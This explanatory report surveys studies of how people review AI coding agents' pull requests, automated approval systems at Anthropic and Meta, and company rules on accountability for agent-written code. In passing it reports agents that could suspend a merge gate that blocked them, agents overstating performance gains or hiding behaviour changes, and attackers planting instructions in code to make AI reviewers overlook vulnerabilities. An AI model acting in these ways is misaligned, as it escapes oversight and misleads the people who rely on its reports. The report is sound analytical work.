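The low overall figure therefore comes mostly from the other repositories. Subtracting one set of counts from the other shows that people took part in only about 10% of agents' pull requests there, and that about 74% had no recorded review. Without a comparison with human-written pull requests, it is impossible to tell whether those projects reviewed everyone's changes lightly or were especially relaxed about agents.

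In the shared repositories, about 26% of people's comments on agents' changes were instructions to an AI tool, such as telling it to fix a formatting error, compared with 1.6% on people's changes. Duma and colleagues count such an instruction as human participation, though somebody can give it without reading the diff. They also count a bare "lgtm" as human review. But they treat a pull request without comments as unreviewed, so if Tom had read Nadia's change for an hour and approved it silently, they would have counted it in the 61.4%.

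Chung and Hassan sorted their pull requests, which also came from AIDev, by who started the work and who approved it. They found that people approved nearly all merged changes, but they defined the "approver" as the account that merged the change, so the finding doesn't show whether anyone reviewed the changes first.

Their reconstruction of each pull request's history is more informative. It shows that 76.5% of pull requests from Codex, OpenAI's agent, were merged with no recorded review stage. About half of those from Cursor and Devin entered review, as did 90.3% of those from Copilot. But they counted a pull request as entering review as soon as anyone requested a review, so the Copilot figure may include changes that the requested reviewer never opened.

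Differences between the projects that chose each tool, including whether they require an approval at all, probably explain some of why Codex's users seem less careful in review than Copilot's. Chung and Hassan checked 34 repositories that used both kinds of tool and found that the difference in review partly reversed.

Cynthia and colleagues provide the clearest numbers on operators who merge alone. In 6,337 (93%) of 6,819 accepted agent pull requests, the same developer assigned the task and merged the result. Only 22% of the accepted pull requests had any review comments. Developers merged about three-quarters without adding a commit of their own, which could mean that the agent's work was good or that nobody checked it.

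Some developers also merged without any automated checks. Cynthia and colleagues split developers into core contributors, the most active fifth of their sample, and peripheral ones. When the operator also merged the change, no checks had run on 19.1% of peripheral developers' changes and 11.2% of core developers' changes. A small project may have no checks to run, but these changes could still lack both usual sources of evidence, a second person and a test suite.

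*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public repositories from 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. Someone other than the author had formally reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no trace of AI. The rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for pull requests with such a trace.

The gap disappeared when the study weighted its figures by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people accounted for it. The review rate fell below 30% among what the study calls fleet operators, presumably people running many agents at once. A team that looked only at its average review rate could easily miss such a person.

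He and colleagues studied a private company where human review was declining for all changes. AI-authored changes there were no less likely to get human review than other changes by the same author in the same month. So agents' changes don't always receive less attention than people's, and review seems thinnest where one person can both direct an agent and merge its work.

### Approval in the same repositories

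*Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that reviewers approved agents' work less readily than people's, which suggests they were not simply approving whatever agents submitted. The study took every pull request opened in the first half of 2025 in the five repositories with the most from both agents and people, then removed from the human group those that bots had submitted or AI had evidently written. That left 1,059 pull requests from agents, almost all by Devin, and 953 from people.

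| Step | Agents' pull requests | People's pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Another account reviewed or commented | 89% | 95% |
| Another account approved | 35% | 53% |
| Merged, among those approved | 95% | 96% |
| Merged, among those not approved | 12% | 61% |
| Merged overall | 41% | 80% |
| Merged by someone other than the author | 39% | 35% |

Once another account had approved a change, its chance of being merged was almost the same whether an agent or a person had written it. Agents' changes failed before that point, because fewer of them were approved and few were merged without approval. Human changes were often merged without it. When maintainers' projects merged a human change that nobody else had approved, the author merged it 88% of the time. In the repository of Airbyte, a company that makes software for moving data, other people approved only 17 of 162 human pull requests, but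 152 were merged.

The weakest check in these repositories was therefore the one on people merging their own work. If Nadia's agent submits its code through her account, and the project lets her merge without an approval, the agent's change can also be merged without one.

A case from crewAI, an open-source toolkit for building AI agents, shows how much the submitter can matter. Devin opened a pull request that deleted two lines that, according to its description, duplicated some results. Nobody approved it, and Devin closed it for inactivity eight days later. Four weeks later, a human developer proposed deleting the same two lines. Another contributor approved the change within seven minutes, and the developer merged it seven minutes after that.

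Seven minutes is plenty of time to review two lines, so this approval was not obviously a rubber stamp. The developer may also have explained elsewhere why the change was urgent. But the code itself can't explain the different outcomes.

Studies of larger samples found a similar pattern. In *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful*, Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues (2026) modelled the outcomes of 40,214 pull requests and found that the submitter's attributes mattered most, for both agents and people. Qi and colleagues collected 1,262 agent-written performance fixes and found that acceptance rose from roughly a third to 70% as the agent built up a record of merged work in the repository. They found no association between acceptance and whether a fix came with tests.

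Trusting a contributor with a good record is sensible when reading time is short. It becomes a problem if the reviewer stops reading, because forty good changes don't show that the forty-first handles a late payment correctly.

### Where reviewers look harder

When people do discuss an agent's code, the discussion tends to run longer than it does for human-written code. Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, analysed 278,790 conversations attached to particular lines of code in 300 open-source projects and reported 11.8% more rounds of discussion when people reviewed agent-written code.

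A "round" here is one comment, not a review of the whole pull request. Conversations about human-written code averaged 1.76 comments, so the increase is about a fifth of a comment. The increase also includes the agents' own replies. In one 16-turn conversation, an agent offered to open a separate pull request, then admitted that it couldn't, and the reviewer complained that it should have said so before offering. That exchange took up the reviewer's time without adding scrutiny of the code.

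More discussion also didn't mean more correction. After a person's initial comments, 47.6% of conversations about human-written code led directly to a related change that survived to the merge, compared with 17.5% of those about agent-written code. Further discussion of agent-written code sometimes produced a change later. Questions about purpose and design made up 31% of reviewers' opening comments on human-written code and 17% on agent-written code, perhaps because reviewers doubted that an agent could explain why it had done something.

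The result is compatible with Duma and colleagues' figures because the two studies count different things. Zhong and colleagues studied conversations, so they didn't count changes merged without one. Just 6,519 of those conversations involved a person reviewing an agent's code. If a project's maintainers merge nine agent changes unread and argue at length about the tenth, the project will have both a low review rate and long conversations.

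Better evidence that maintainers read the code comes from pull requests whose descriptions don't match it. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026) identified 406 agent pull requests with serious mismatches. Maintainers accepted 28.3% of them, compared with 80.0% of the rest. Those they accepted took an average of 55.8 hours to merge, compared with 16.0 hours for the others. The association remained after the study controlled for change size, task type and agent.

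A reviewer has to compare the description with the diff to notice a mismatch, so some reviewers probably made that comparison. The mismatched changes may also have had other faults that led reviewers to reject them. Maintainers still accepted more than a quarter of the mismatched changes.

*When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (Nachuma and Zibran, 2026) also reports an association between review and merging, using the same 33,596 pull requests as Duma and colleagues. Having at least one review was the strongest predictor of a merge, after controlling for the agent, the size of the change and several other factors. Adding tests or making more commits had little independent effect.

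This doesn't mean that review improved the changes. Nachuma and Zibran suggest that reviewers spend their time on changes that already look viable, which would produce the same association. Their measure counts any review, including the many in this dataset that came from AI tools alone. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) found slightly more review comments on unmerged changes than on merged ones, so receiving any review may predict a merge even though a long discussion does not.

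Nachuma and Zibran also read 60 pull requests closely. In all 30 that were merged, a reviewer gave specific feedback and the agent acted on it. This partly hand-picked sample can't be typical of merged changes, since most agent pull requests in AIDev have no recorded review. But it does show that some maintainers review agents' work much as they would a junior colleague's.

These studies suggest that scrutiny depends heavily on who controls the merge. An agent with its own account is usually an outsider, so its changes have to wait for a maintainer to notice them and be persuaded to approve them, and many are never approved. An agent working for a maintainer, or through that maintainer's account, has to satisfy only its operator. Nachuma and Zibran found that 82.6% of Codex's pull requests were merged and that the median time to a decision was under an hour, compared with 43.0% and 13 hours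 for Copilot.

### Duplicated code and polite reviewers

*More Code, Less Reuse* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to examining whether reviewers overlook a particular fault. It measures how often agents write a new function when the project already has one that does much the same job. If the shop already had a function for retrying failed requests and Nadia's agent wrote another, a later developer might fix a bug in one copy and forget the other.

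Huang and colleagues used a model that turns each function into a list of numbers, so that functions with similar behaviour get similar lists even if their wording differs. For every pull request, they compared the new functions with the existing ones and kept the highest similarity score. They left out functions that the author had only moved or renamed. Across 617 pull requests in the crewAI repository, the score averaged 0.29 for agents and 0.15 for people.

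Huang and colleagues then used a second model to classify the emotional tone of reviewers' comments in a wider set of 3,858 Python pull requests. Most comments were neutral. Comments on agents' changes were more often neutral, joyful or sad than comments on people's changes, and less often showed anger, disgust, fear or surprise. They conclude that plausible-looking code makes reviewers less vigilant, so duplication builds up unnoticed.

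The duplication finding is useful, but the conclusion about reviewers goes too far. The study didn't check whether anyone noticed the duplicated functions, and a reviewer can point out a fault politely. People may see no point in getting angry with a bot. The study also measured duplication in proposed changes, whether or not anyone merged them. In the period that Qi and colleagues examined, another account approved only 31 of 283 agent pull requests in crewAI.

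Some of the politeness that Huang and colleagues measured may have been one AI's reaction to another's code. Qi and colleagues found that 220 of those 283 pull requests carried a comment from a maintainer's account stating that "a crew of AI Agents" had made the review. In 162 of them, that was the only comment from anyone but the author. Huang and colleagues excluded bots' comments, but a filter based on account type could have let these through.

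### What happened after the merge

Thin review matters only if it lets through changes that later fail. The best evidence on this is still older work by McIntosh and colleagues, which linked low reviewer participation to later defects in human-written code. Researchers have begun to track agent-written changes after they are merged, but have done little to relate the outcomes to how carefully the changes were reviewed.

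Qi and colleagues tested whether merged changes worked as claimed. They chose 30 performance fixes, meant to make software run faster or use fewer resources, and ran the code before and after each one. Eighteen delivered a real improvement, three improved performance by less than the agent had claimed, and nine brought no significant gain or made performance worse.

Fourteen of the 30 also changed the software's behavior in ways their descriptions didn't mention. In ten of these, the new code failed or gave a different result on inputs it was supposed to handle. One fix to a rate limiter, which stops a client from sending too many requests, let a blocked client back in once more than 1,024 clients were active. A faster search in a Java library could miss an entry if someone had added the entries in descending order, and the project had to fix that later.

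The agents' own tests would rarely have revealed a problem to a reviewer. Of the 28 fixes whose tests ran on the old code, 17 had tests that passed there too, so a pass couldn't show that the fix had achieved anything. In one pull request to cal.com, a scheduling service, Devin reported cutting a calculation from about six seconds to 70 milliseconds. One maintainer suggested a stricter time limit for the new test, another approved the change, and the first maintainer merged it 1.1 hours after it opened. By the usual signs, this was a decent review, with two people and a specific comment, but nobody reported repeating the measurement, so the main claim apparently went unchecked.

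These 30 fixes don't give a failure rate for agents' code in general, because Qi and colleagues picked changes that they could run in isolation, which favoured small ones whose gains vanish easily. The failures show that approval is weak evidence of success, but not that more review would have prevented them, since the study didn't compare well-reviewed fixes with barely reviewed ones. Qi and colleagues report that Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy reached a similar view from 1,210 merged bug fixes, where merging was a weak indicator of the quality of the code that followed.

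Reverts are hard to use as a measure of failure. He et al. found that AI-authored pull requests were less likely to be reverts, which undo somebody else's change. That finding doesn't measure how often teams later had to undo the AI's changes. Nachuma and Zibran decided against using reverts as an outcome because reverts can come from redesign or routine maintenance as well as defects.

A more promising method is to look for later repairs directly. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) searches for follow-up fixes to merged agent pull requests and uses people and a language model to confirm that each one repairs the earlier change. Researchers could combine those fixes with a record of who reviewed the original pull requests and how.

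Reviewers tend to examine risky changes more closely, which complicates any comparison between depth of review and later failures. If Tom spends an hour on payment code and ten seconds on a spelling correction, the payment code will probably still fail more often. A fair comparison needs changes of similar size and risk, or a team willing to assign the depth of review at random. Similarly, a count of vulnerabilities in merged code is weak evidence about the effect of review unless similar changes received different amounts of it.

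### Who is missing from the samples

Researchers can study public repositories, but most commercial code is private. Restricting AIDev to projects with 100 stars leaves under 4% of its pull requests. This filter removes many toy projects, but a popular tool can still have a single maintainer who reviews and merges alone. The findings may therefore describe hobby projects and open-source companies better than a bank's payments team.

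A few tools and projects also strongly influence the averages. Codex produced about 70% of the pull requests in Chung and Hassan's sample, so an overall average mostly describes how people used Codex. The sample probably also leaves out some of the most heavily reviewed changes. Chung and Hassan excluded 42% of Copilot's pull requests because the records didn't show an outcome, and most of those had hit a limit of 30 recorded events.

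Unmarked agent work may be the most serious problem. Researchers usually recognise an agent by its account, its branch name or a line crediting it as co-author. At Bashi AI, a study relying on such markers would have counted as human about two-thirds of the changes that Manji attributed to agents. Duma and colleagues removed 1,044 pull requests from their human group after finding signs of automation, but any automated pull requests without such signs would have remained.

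Missing undisclosed agent pull requests can distort a comparison of merge rates in either direction. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) examined files that define servers and networks, and identified 27,842 such pull requests. Maintainers merged 87.4% of them, compared with 78.9% of people's, but within the same repositories the agents' merge rate was 4 points lower than people's. The undisclosed agents evidently worked in projects that merged most pull requests, so comparing only the overall rates would suggest that maintainers preferred the agents' code.

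Finally, the data are old for this subject. About 94% of Chung and Hassan's pull requests date from the second and third quarters of 2025, when agents were much less capable and many maintainers were seeing their work for the first time. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* found that the share of agents' pull requests with no review, averaged across repositories, had fallen from over half to about 12% by February 2026, compared with about 14% for people's pull requests. If AI reviewers account for much of that fall, people may be reading no more of the code than before.

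## Automated approval of low-risk changes

A team that can't read every change could openly let some merge unread. Anthropic and Meta now use software to estimate how risky each change is, and they merge many of the safest ones without anyone's approval so that people have time to read the rest. Vendors have also begun to offer AI reviewers that approve changes themselves.

### How the Claude Code team merges a change

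Claude writes about 90% of the code of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Wang (2026), in *How the Claude Code team does code review*, describes the path of a typical change:

1. Before anyone opens a pull request, Claude runs the tests, the build and a linter, a tool that flags suspicious code. A second agent reads the diff in a fresh context, without the first agent's conversation.
2. CI checks the code, runs the tests on several platforms and packages the program. A failure blocks the merge.
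3. Several agents look for bugs in parallel. Other agents vote on each finding, and the system ranks the survivors by severity.
4. A separate pass looks for security problems. An open finding from either review blocks the merge.
5. A classifier decides whether no person, one person or two people must approve the change. Some parts of the code always need a person.
6. A merge queue runs the checks again on the latest main code with the change applied, in case another merge has broken it.
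7. The new code starts behind a flag, a switch that turns a feature on or off without a new release. Anthropic's employees use it first, and the stable version gets it last.
8. The author and the engineer on call watch for trouble. They can turn off the flag, fix the code or revert the change.

*Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026), a developer's blog post about the process, lists billing among the parts that always need a person. If the shop had the same rule, Nadia's retry code would still go to Tom. The agents might or might not have spotted the double payment first. A feature flag would have helped either way, because the shop could have tried the retry on staff orders first and charged a few colleagues twice instead of customers.

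The team also had to cap the number of review rounds. One pull request went through more than 50 overnight, so the AI reviewer now stops after three and asks the author to rethink the change. The team turns every past incident into a test case for the reviewer, and drops any change to its prompts, tools or model that doesn't raise the reviewer's score on those tests. As a result, the team probably knows more about its AI reviewer's record than most teams know about the records of their human reviewers.

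### More merges, fewer reverts per merge

From June to September 2026, the number of pull requests merged into Claude Code more than doubled, while the share the team had to revert fell by more than 40%. Wang calls revert and incident rates a guardrail. If they rise, the team has only moved people's time from reviewing code to repairing it.

The total number of reverts may still have risen. If merges exactly doubled and the reverted share fell by exactly 40%, there would be 20% more reverts (2 × 0.6 = 1.2). The share could also have fallen for reasons unrelated to how the team assigns reviewers, such as better models writing the code. Teams can also turn off a feature flag or fix a bug with a further change instead of reverting, so a team that gets better at both will revert less even if its code is no better.

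Honeycomb, which sells software for monitoring live systems, reports a less favorable result. Its merges on peak weekdays rose from about 30 to about 74 as AI came to write most of its new code, and Honeycomb says incidents grew roughly in line with the number of changes. It now aims to make each failure easy to contain instead of holding the number of incidents flat. That may be a sensible way to run the company, but customers still face more incidents, even though the rate per merge is roughly steady.

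Anthropic and Honeycomb both describe practices that their own products support. Anthropic launched a commercial version of its process less than six weeks after publishing its account.

### What "You land it, you own it" asks of someone who hasn't read the code

The Claude Code team's ownership rule can't require whoever merges a change to have read every line. Wang says the goal is for most pull requests to merge with at most one human involved, who can be the author. In the lowest tier, Nadia might be the only person who has looked at her change.

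Bakker gives a workable account of what the person accountable for a change would still need to know: which public interfaces it adds or alters, how it changes the software's behaviour, and where the gaps are. She must also make sure the change is tested enough, though agents can do the testing. For the retry code, she would have to know that the server may now send a payment twice, but not how the retry loop is written.

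After the merge, the owner watches the release and repairs what breaks. The rule therefore requires less reading before the merge and more attention after it. That works well for a feature that someone can turn off in a minute, but much less well for a change that deletes customers' records, because the owner can't bring the records back even if she responds at once.

It can also be unclear who owns a change. According to Willison's notes on a conversation with the team, Claude Tag, an agent that people direct through Slack, lands 65% of the team's product engineering pull requests. The owner is presumably whoever requested the change, even though the agent landed it.

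Even a developer who starts the process herself may own code she has never seen. Osmani (2026) explains in *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code* that the command `/ship` opens a pull request in the user's name, reviews it, and fixes the problems it classifies as real. It then monitors the pull request for up to seven days and works on failed checks, conflicts and reviewers' comments. If Nadia ran it on Monday and merged on Thursday, she would own three days of an agent's repairs as well as the code she had started with. To meet Bakker's standard, she would have to look at the pull request again before merging.

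### Meta's separate routes for people and bots

Meta's system, RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review), sorts changes by where they came from before it considers what they do. Adams and colleagues describe four routes:

| Source of the change | AI review of each change | Risk score needed | Human review if it passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A script that always makes the same kind of edit | No | None | None, because people vetted the script |
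| A script that uses an AI model | Yes | Usually among the safest 20% | None |
| A "runbook", a stored prompt that an AI agent follows | Yes | Safest 20%, or 50% for approved runbooks with a good record | None |
| A person | Yes | Safest 5% by default | After the merge, or none if it also passes stricter tests |

The risk score comes from a machine-learning model that predicts how likely a change is to cause a production incident, a failure in the live service. The AI reviewer then reads the code and sorts each edit into a safe category, such as removing unused code or adding tests, or a risky one, such as large structural changes or possible security holes. It approves the change only if every edit falls into a safe category and its confidence is at least 8 out of 10. RADAR sends all other changes to a person.

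To qualify for automated approval, a runbook must also have caused no production incidents and had few reverts and few rejections by people over the previous 60 days. Meta permanently blocks some runbooks that have caused incidents or that touch sensitive code. Approved bot changes wait for a set period before they merge, so a person can still reject them.

A person's change can't be approved automatically if it touches open-source code or code covered by SOX, the US financial-reporting law. The author must also belong to an on-call rotation, which means someone has agreed to respond to alerts. Nadia's retry code would probably have failed the default test, since a change to payment logic is unlikely to be among the safest 5%.

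By the time of the study, RADAR had reviewed 535,290 diffs and merged 331,720. The diffs it merged had a third of the revert rate of other diffs and a fiftieth of the incident rate. These low rates mostly show that RADAR picks safe changes, since a system that approved only spelling corrections would have even lower ones. Meta doesn't compare RADAR's diffs with equally safe changes that people reviewed, which would be the useful comparison.

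According to a footnote in the paper, Meta's experts examined every incident and deemed none "to have been detected by a human reviewer", which probably means they thought human review would have prevented none of them. But the experts were judging with hindsight and worked for Meta, as did everyone who wrote the paper.

Adams and colleagues report that RADAR cut the median time to close a diff by "over 330%". This figure is hard to use because a time can't fall by more than 100%. They may mean that human-reviewed diffs took several times as long. The reported 35% reduction in the time diffs spent in review is mathematically possible.

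Meta also relaxed one threshold from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%, and the approval rate then reached 60%. The paper concludes that this didn't reduce safety, but it doesn't report the earlier approval rate or separate failure rates for the two periods.

### Approvals from Copilot and Claude

GitHub let Copilot's approval count towards the number of approvals a repository requires. When Anthropic launched its code reviewer in March, it said in *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* that the tool wouldn't approve pull requests because "that's still a human call". But on 23 November, Anthropic introduced Claude Ship, a set of three agents that review a pull request, repair it and decide whether to approve it. KIberblick's *Claude Ship* (2026) calls the approving agent the most delicate of the three and describes it as Anthropic catching up with GitHub.

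The approving agent, still in beta, follows a policy file in the repository. According to Anthropic's *Claude Approvals*, the file can set how many people must approve a change to each part of the code and where Claude may approve. If several rules cover a change, the strictest applies. The agent reads the policy from the main version of the code, so a pull request can't loosen the rules for its own approval. Bashi AI's agents, by contrast, could suspend the merge gate whenever it blocked them.

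A team can do without human approval for a low-risk change either by requiring no approval or by letting a machine give the required one. The code gets the same checks in both cases, but only machine approval leaves an approval on record, and a busy auditor counting approvals may not check whether a person or a machine gave it.

According to paddo, the Claude Code team never counts an agent's approval as a person's. An Anthropic course tells teams that use the company's reviewer to require a code owner's approval. Both precautions preserve the meaning of a human approval, as long as the code owners are people and their agents don't share their logins.

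### The case for ending mandatory review

Meta and Anthropic justify automation for changes they consider safe, but Martin Monperrus, a computer scientist at KTH in Stockholm, wants to make it the default. In *The End of Code Review*, he argues that agents can already serve every purpose of review more cheaply than people can. He says they can look for defects, enforce a style, explain a change to colleagues and keep documentation current, all without getting tired.

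He also thinks the usual compromise, in which agents write code and people must review it, is the worst arrangement. The reviewers can't keep up, so they approve changes without checking them properly, and the company gets the delay of a review without the assurance. He would replace human approval with a signed-off report of test coverage, security scans, style checks and the reviewing agent's reasoning. People would still approve high-risk changes, new kinds of architecture, and regulated code for which a named person must be legally accountable.

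The criticism of the compromise is strong because Tom, in the shop, has time to read only about a third of the code he is sent, and approving code he hasn't read adds nothing to the agent's approval. This shows that rushed human review is poor, but it doesn't show that agents review code well. A company could also respond by merging fewer changes, which Monperrus doesn't seriously consider.

His evidence about agents is weaker. Much of it comes from SWE-bench, a test in which agents fix reported bugs in open-source projects. The best agents went from solving under 2% of the tasks to more than 80%, and agents have continued to improve. But an agent fixing a reported bug is told that the bug exists and roughly what it does, while a reviewer has to decide whether there is any problem to find.

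The paper has no new data on whether teams that drop human review ship more bugs. It also calls agents' reviews deterministic, meaning the same input always gives the same result, which isn't generally true of language models.

### How often machine reviewers are right

Anthropic says that the share of its pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54% after it introduced its AI reviewer. These figures don't show whether the tool's comments are correct.

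The more dangerous error for a tool that approves changes is missing a real bug, and counting the tool's comments cannot reveal that error. An approving agent could make only correct comments and still miss the double payment.

Faster review is not automatically better, according to a study by Zhong, Noei, Adams and Zou discussed in Vaughan (2026). The study covered 1.02 million pull requests in 207 GitHub projects from May 2022 to February 2026, and compared the period before AI reviewers arrived with the periods after.

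The most direct evidence on missed bugs is also the roughest. paddo has a second company's model review code after Claude has reviewed it. In about five weeks of logs, he could match 51 of these second reviews to Claude's review of the same change. The second model found at least one real bug in 45 of them and a serious one in 29. One of these was a refund that the software counted twice after a payment service timed out, which is nearly the same as Nadia's bug.

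He lists the problems with these numbers himself. Some commits landed between the two reviews, so some of the bugs were new. A single pull request accounts for 12 of the 29 serious cases, and his Claude reviews ran at only medium effort. Claude also judged which of the second model's findings were real. He didn't run a second Claude review for comparison, and a second look by the same model might have found some of the same bugs.

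### When the writer and the reviewer share a blind spot

Every reviewer in the Claude Code team's process is Claude, including the agents that vote. paddo objects that five copies of Claude would share any blind spot Claude has. In his tests, one Claude model failed the same two checks on the same change in all four runs, while a Google model passed them every time. A fresh context doesn't solve this, because it removes the first agent's reasoning but not the training the two agents share.

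*The End of Code Review* concedes the danger and proposes requiring several independent reviewers, preferably based on different models, to agree before a change goes through. Using a second model is cheap and probably worthwhile for payment code, but it raises false alarms that someone or something has to filter out. In paddo's logs, about a quarter of the second models' findings were wrong.

For reasons unrelated to training, different models can also lack the same information, such as the fact that the payment company may confirm a payment late. On one of paddo's test changes, no model from any laboratory succeeded. The Claude Code team tests its reviewer on past incidents. If the shop did the same, every later test of its reviewer would include the double payment, but this would help only after the first customers had paid twice.

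Shared blind spots matter more if an attacker is looking for them. The attacker can hide instructions in a comment or other text in the code, telling a reviewing agent to overlook a vulnerability. Monperrus says that no complete defence exists and that people don't have this weakness. Fooling an AI reviewer does no immediate harm if it only comments on changes, but may let the attacker's code in if it can approve them.

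Some tools restrict whose comments they read. By default, `/ship` reads only those from its user, people with write access and Claude's own GitHub app, according to Osmani. But a reviewer still has to read the code itself, whoever wrote it, so a team that accepts changes from strangers has good reason to have a person approve them.

### Changes in the wrong tier

Risk tiers fail when a dangerous change looks safe. Nadia's edit, for example, was a dozen tidy lines that passed every test. A classifier that relied mostly on size and style might well have approved it without human review.

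A rule that a person must always approve changes to payment code would have caught it, and such rules are easy to predict. But they also send a spelling fix in the payment folder to Tom, and miss a change to a shared timer elsewhere that affects payments. This is why the Claude Code team and Meta both combine fixed rules with a judgement about each change.

In an example from Adams and colleagues, flagging the riskiest 10% of changes catches 60% of those that cause incidents. A flagged change is then about 13 times as likely to cause an incident as an unflagged one, but the unflagged 90% still include four in ten of the harmful changes. Meta's automatic routes are stricter than approving that whole 90%, since they admit at most the safest half of changes, and the AI reviewer checks most changes again.

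Each organisation within Meta can choose its own thresholds, and one relaxed the limit for bots so far that it effectively bypassed the score and relied on the AI reviewer instead. The people who choose a threshold are usually the people waiting for the merges, so thresholds will probably loosen over time.

Monperrus would have agents pass a change to a person whenever they are uncertain. He acknowledges that a model may approve a change without mentioning a doubt that a human reviewer would have raised, and proposes training the models to say when they don't know. Until models do this reliably, a team could check its risk tiers by sending a random sample of "safe" changes to careful reviewers who don't know how the classifier rated them. If the reviewers found serious bugs in one in fifty, the team would at least have an estimate of how often such bugs get through its lowest tier.

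### Who still knows the code

Osmani recalls in *Agentic Code Review* that, before agents, teams learned how their systems fitted together by reading each other's diffs. This learning was rarely planned, and it stops if software merges most changes without human review. The engineer on call may then have to repair code that no colleague has read.

Wang counts shared understanding as one of the two jobs of code review. The Claude Code team seems to respond to its loss partly by expecting less of it. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports the team's claim that nobody keeps a complete mental model of the code. That was surely true of many large systems before agents, but people who each know a different part of a system can combine their knowledge to reconstruct the whole, which isn't possible if each of them knows very little.

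Monperrus expects agents to write better explanations at merge time than a busy senior engineer would. He accepts that informal conversation would suffer, and suggests pair programming and mentoring to compensate. Unlike a diff read six months ago, an explanation requested now describes the code as it is now. But it comes from the same kind of system that wrote the code, so it may repeat the same mistake.

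Adams and colleagues say that Meta's trade-off is favourable for now because the changes RADAR approves differ from those people usually review. They mention a network analysis but do not present it. The claim is believable for deletions of unused code, which would have taught Tom little. It becomes less believable as the threshold rises from the safest 5% of changes to the safest 50%. New colleagues also learn the codebase from easy changes.

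### Defects that nobody reverts

The case for all these systems relies heavily on revert rates, which are a good measure of failures that lead someone to undo a change. They would include the double payment, because Ines undid that change. They would not include a second retry function that nearly duplicates the first, or a slow memory leak that someone fixes the following spring while working on something else.

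Adams and colleagues acknowledge that teams fix some faults without recording an incident, that some reverts are precautionary, and that their measures don't capture long-term maintainability. The Claude Code team published its four months of figures in October, so faults in the changes it merged in September had little time to appear.

The best defence of the measure is that human review has never been held to a stricter one. Few companies know how many defects that surface slowly were caught by their reviewers. The number may not be small, since reviewers at Microsoft commented more on maintainability than on defects. Tracking each merged change for a year and counting later repairs to the same lines would test both people and machines more fairly. Meta already keeps a 60-day record for every runbook and could start by extending it.

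## Company rules, supplier terms and law on who answers for the code

Only 14% of respondents to the LeadDev survey worked under clearly defined, consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-generated code. Some employers and large software projects have published their standards, most of which specify who answers for the code an agent writes. The shop could copy one of these rules to settle whether Nadia, Tom or Ines answers for the double payment. If a customer sued, the law would determine whether the shop had to pay, and the shop's contract with the agent's supplier would determine whether it could recover any of the money.

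### Whom company rules name

Most of the published rules make the person who submits a change responsible for it. The clearest is UIS DevOps' *Generative AI Usage Policy*, which governs a software group in the University of Cambridge's IT service. When an agent opens a merge request there, the person who ran the agent counts as the submitter. That person must review the changes before asking anyone else to, and is fully responsible for their quality and correctness. Under this policy, Nadia would be responsible for the retry code even though she typed none of it.

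Oxide, which builds server computers, holds engineers responsible for the generated code they use. Mozilla's *Firefox AI Coding Policy* holds contributors accountable for every change they submit to the browser, whatever tools they used. Chromium assigns responsibility to "the human behind the account". At the UK's Ministry of Justice, engineers remain accountable for the quality and safety of the code they produce.

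The Home Office's *SEGAS-00020 Use AI*, a standard for engineers at Britain's interior ministry, instead leaves full accountability with the team and counts only people as team members. Under this rule, the shop would know that the payments team had to answer for the double payment, but not which member to ask.

None of these rules makes the approver or the code owner answer for the change. The Rust programming language project comes closest. Its reviewers must check whether an AI-assisted pull request touches an area where the project forbids AI, but this makes them responsible for enforcing the policy, not for the code. The rules rarely mention senior engineers. The Ministry of Justice makes a technical lead responsible for choosing and overseeing AI tools, but not for each change, and Amazon has reportedly required senior sign-off on some AI-assisted changes.

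The emphasis on the submitter makes sense if the main worry is people passing unread code to their colleagues. But it leaves Tom's position vague, since a team could adopt any of these policies word for word and still disagree about whether he was "on the line" once he had approved the change.

### What the named person must do

Mozilla expects contributors to understand and be able to explain every change they make, so that the reviewer can "double-check the work of a human, not the output of a tool". Oxide's engineers must review generated code before a colleague does. Once the colleague has started, the engineer should not respond to comments by having the model regenerate all the code, because the colleague would then have to start over. PyTorch (2026), a widely used machine-learning library, has different norms depending on where the code is located. Under the most conservative norms,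 a person reads and is responsible for every line.

At UIS DevOps, submitting AI-generated work counts as confirming that the submitter has reviewed it. GitHub's approval has no such definite meaning. Under the UIS DevOps rule, if Nadia submitted the retry code unread, she would be making a false statement even if the code worked.

Chromium requires each change to have two human reviewers who are committers, people with the right to approve and submit changes. An author who is a committer counts as one of the two. This is reasonable when the author has thought the code through, but if an agent wrote the code and the committer named as its author only skimmed it, the change has effectively had one reviewer.

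The rules disagree about disclosure. UIS DevOps requires a line in each commit naming the tool and the model, and the Home Office wants AI-assisted changes marked so that teams can later show how they reviewed and approved them. Oxide worries that an author who volunteers that a model did the work may be implicitly backing away from responsibility for it. That is a fair concern about a remark like "Claude wrote this bit", but it applies less to a line that the tool adds to every commit automatically, as UIS DevOps recommends.

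Tests get less attention than one might expect, though the Home Office requires them for AI-assisted changes. *How we review PRs*, a handbook page from the analytics software company PostHog, assigns some of the testing to the reviewer, who should run the code and try to break it. A reviewer who did that with the retry code might have tested it with a slow reply.

Several organisations also set rules on how much an AI review counts. SparkFabrik's *Gitlab Mr Policy*, from a software company's playbook, requires authors to run an AI reviewer and either apply each suggestion or explain why it doesn't fit before requesting human review. GitLab's *AI in Developer Experience*, a page for one of the company's own teams, calls for "AI-assisted review, not AI-replaced review". Rust's rule is the most carefully worded. Its teams may let code merge without any review or require review by a person, but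 they may not let an AI review replace the person's. Following this rule prevents code that only an AI has reviewed from passing as human-reviewed.

| Rule | Who answers | Understanding | Tests | Disclosure of AI use | Another reader | Stated penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UIS DevOps | Whoever ran the agent | Must review it first | Not required | Required in each commit | Human approval | None |
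| Oxide | The engineer using the model | Must review it first | Not required | Not required | Peer review expected | None |
| Mozilla | The submitter | Must be able to explain every change | Not required | Not required | Peer review expected | None |
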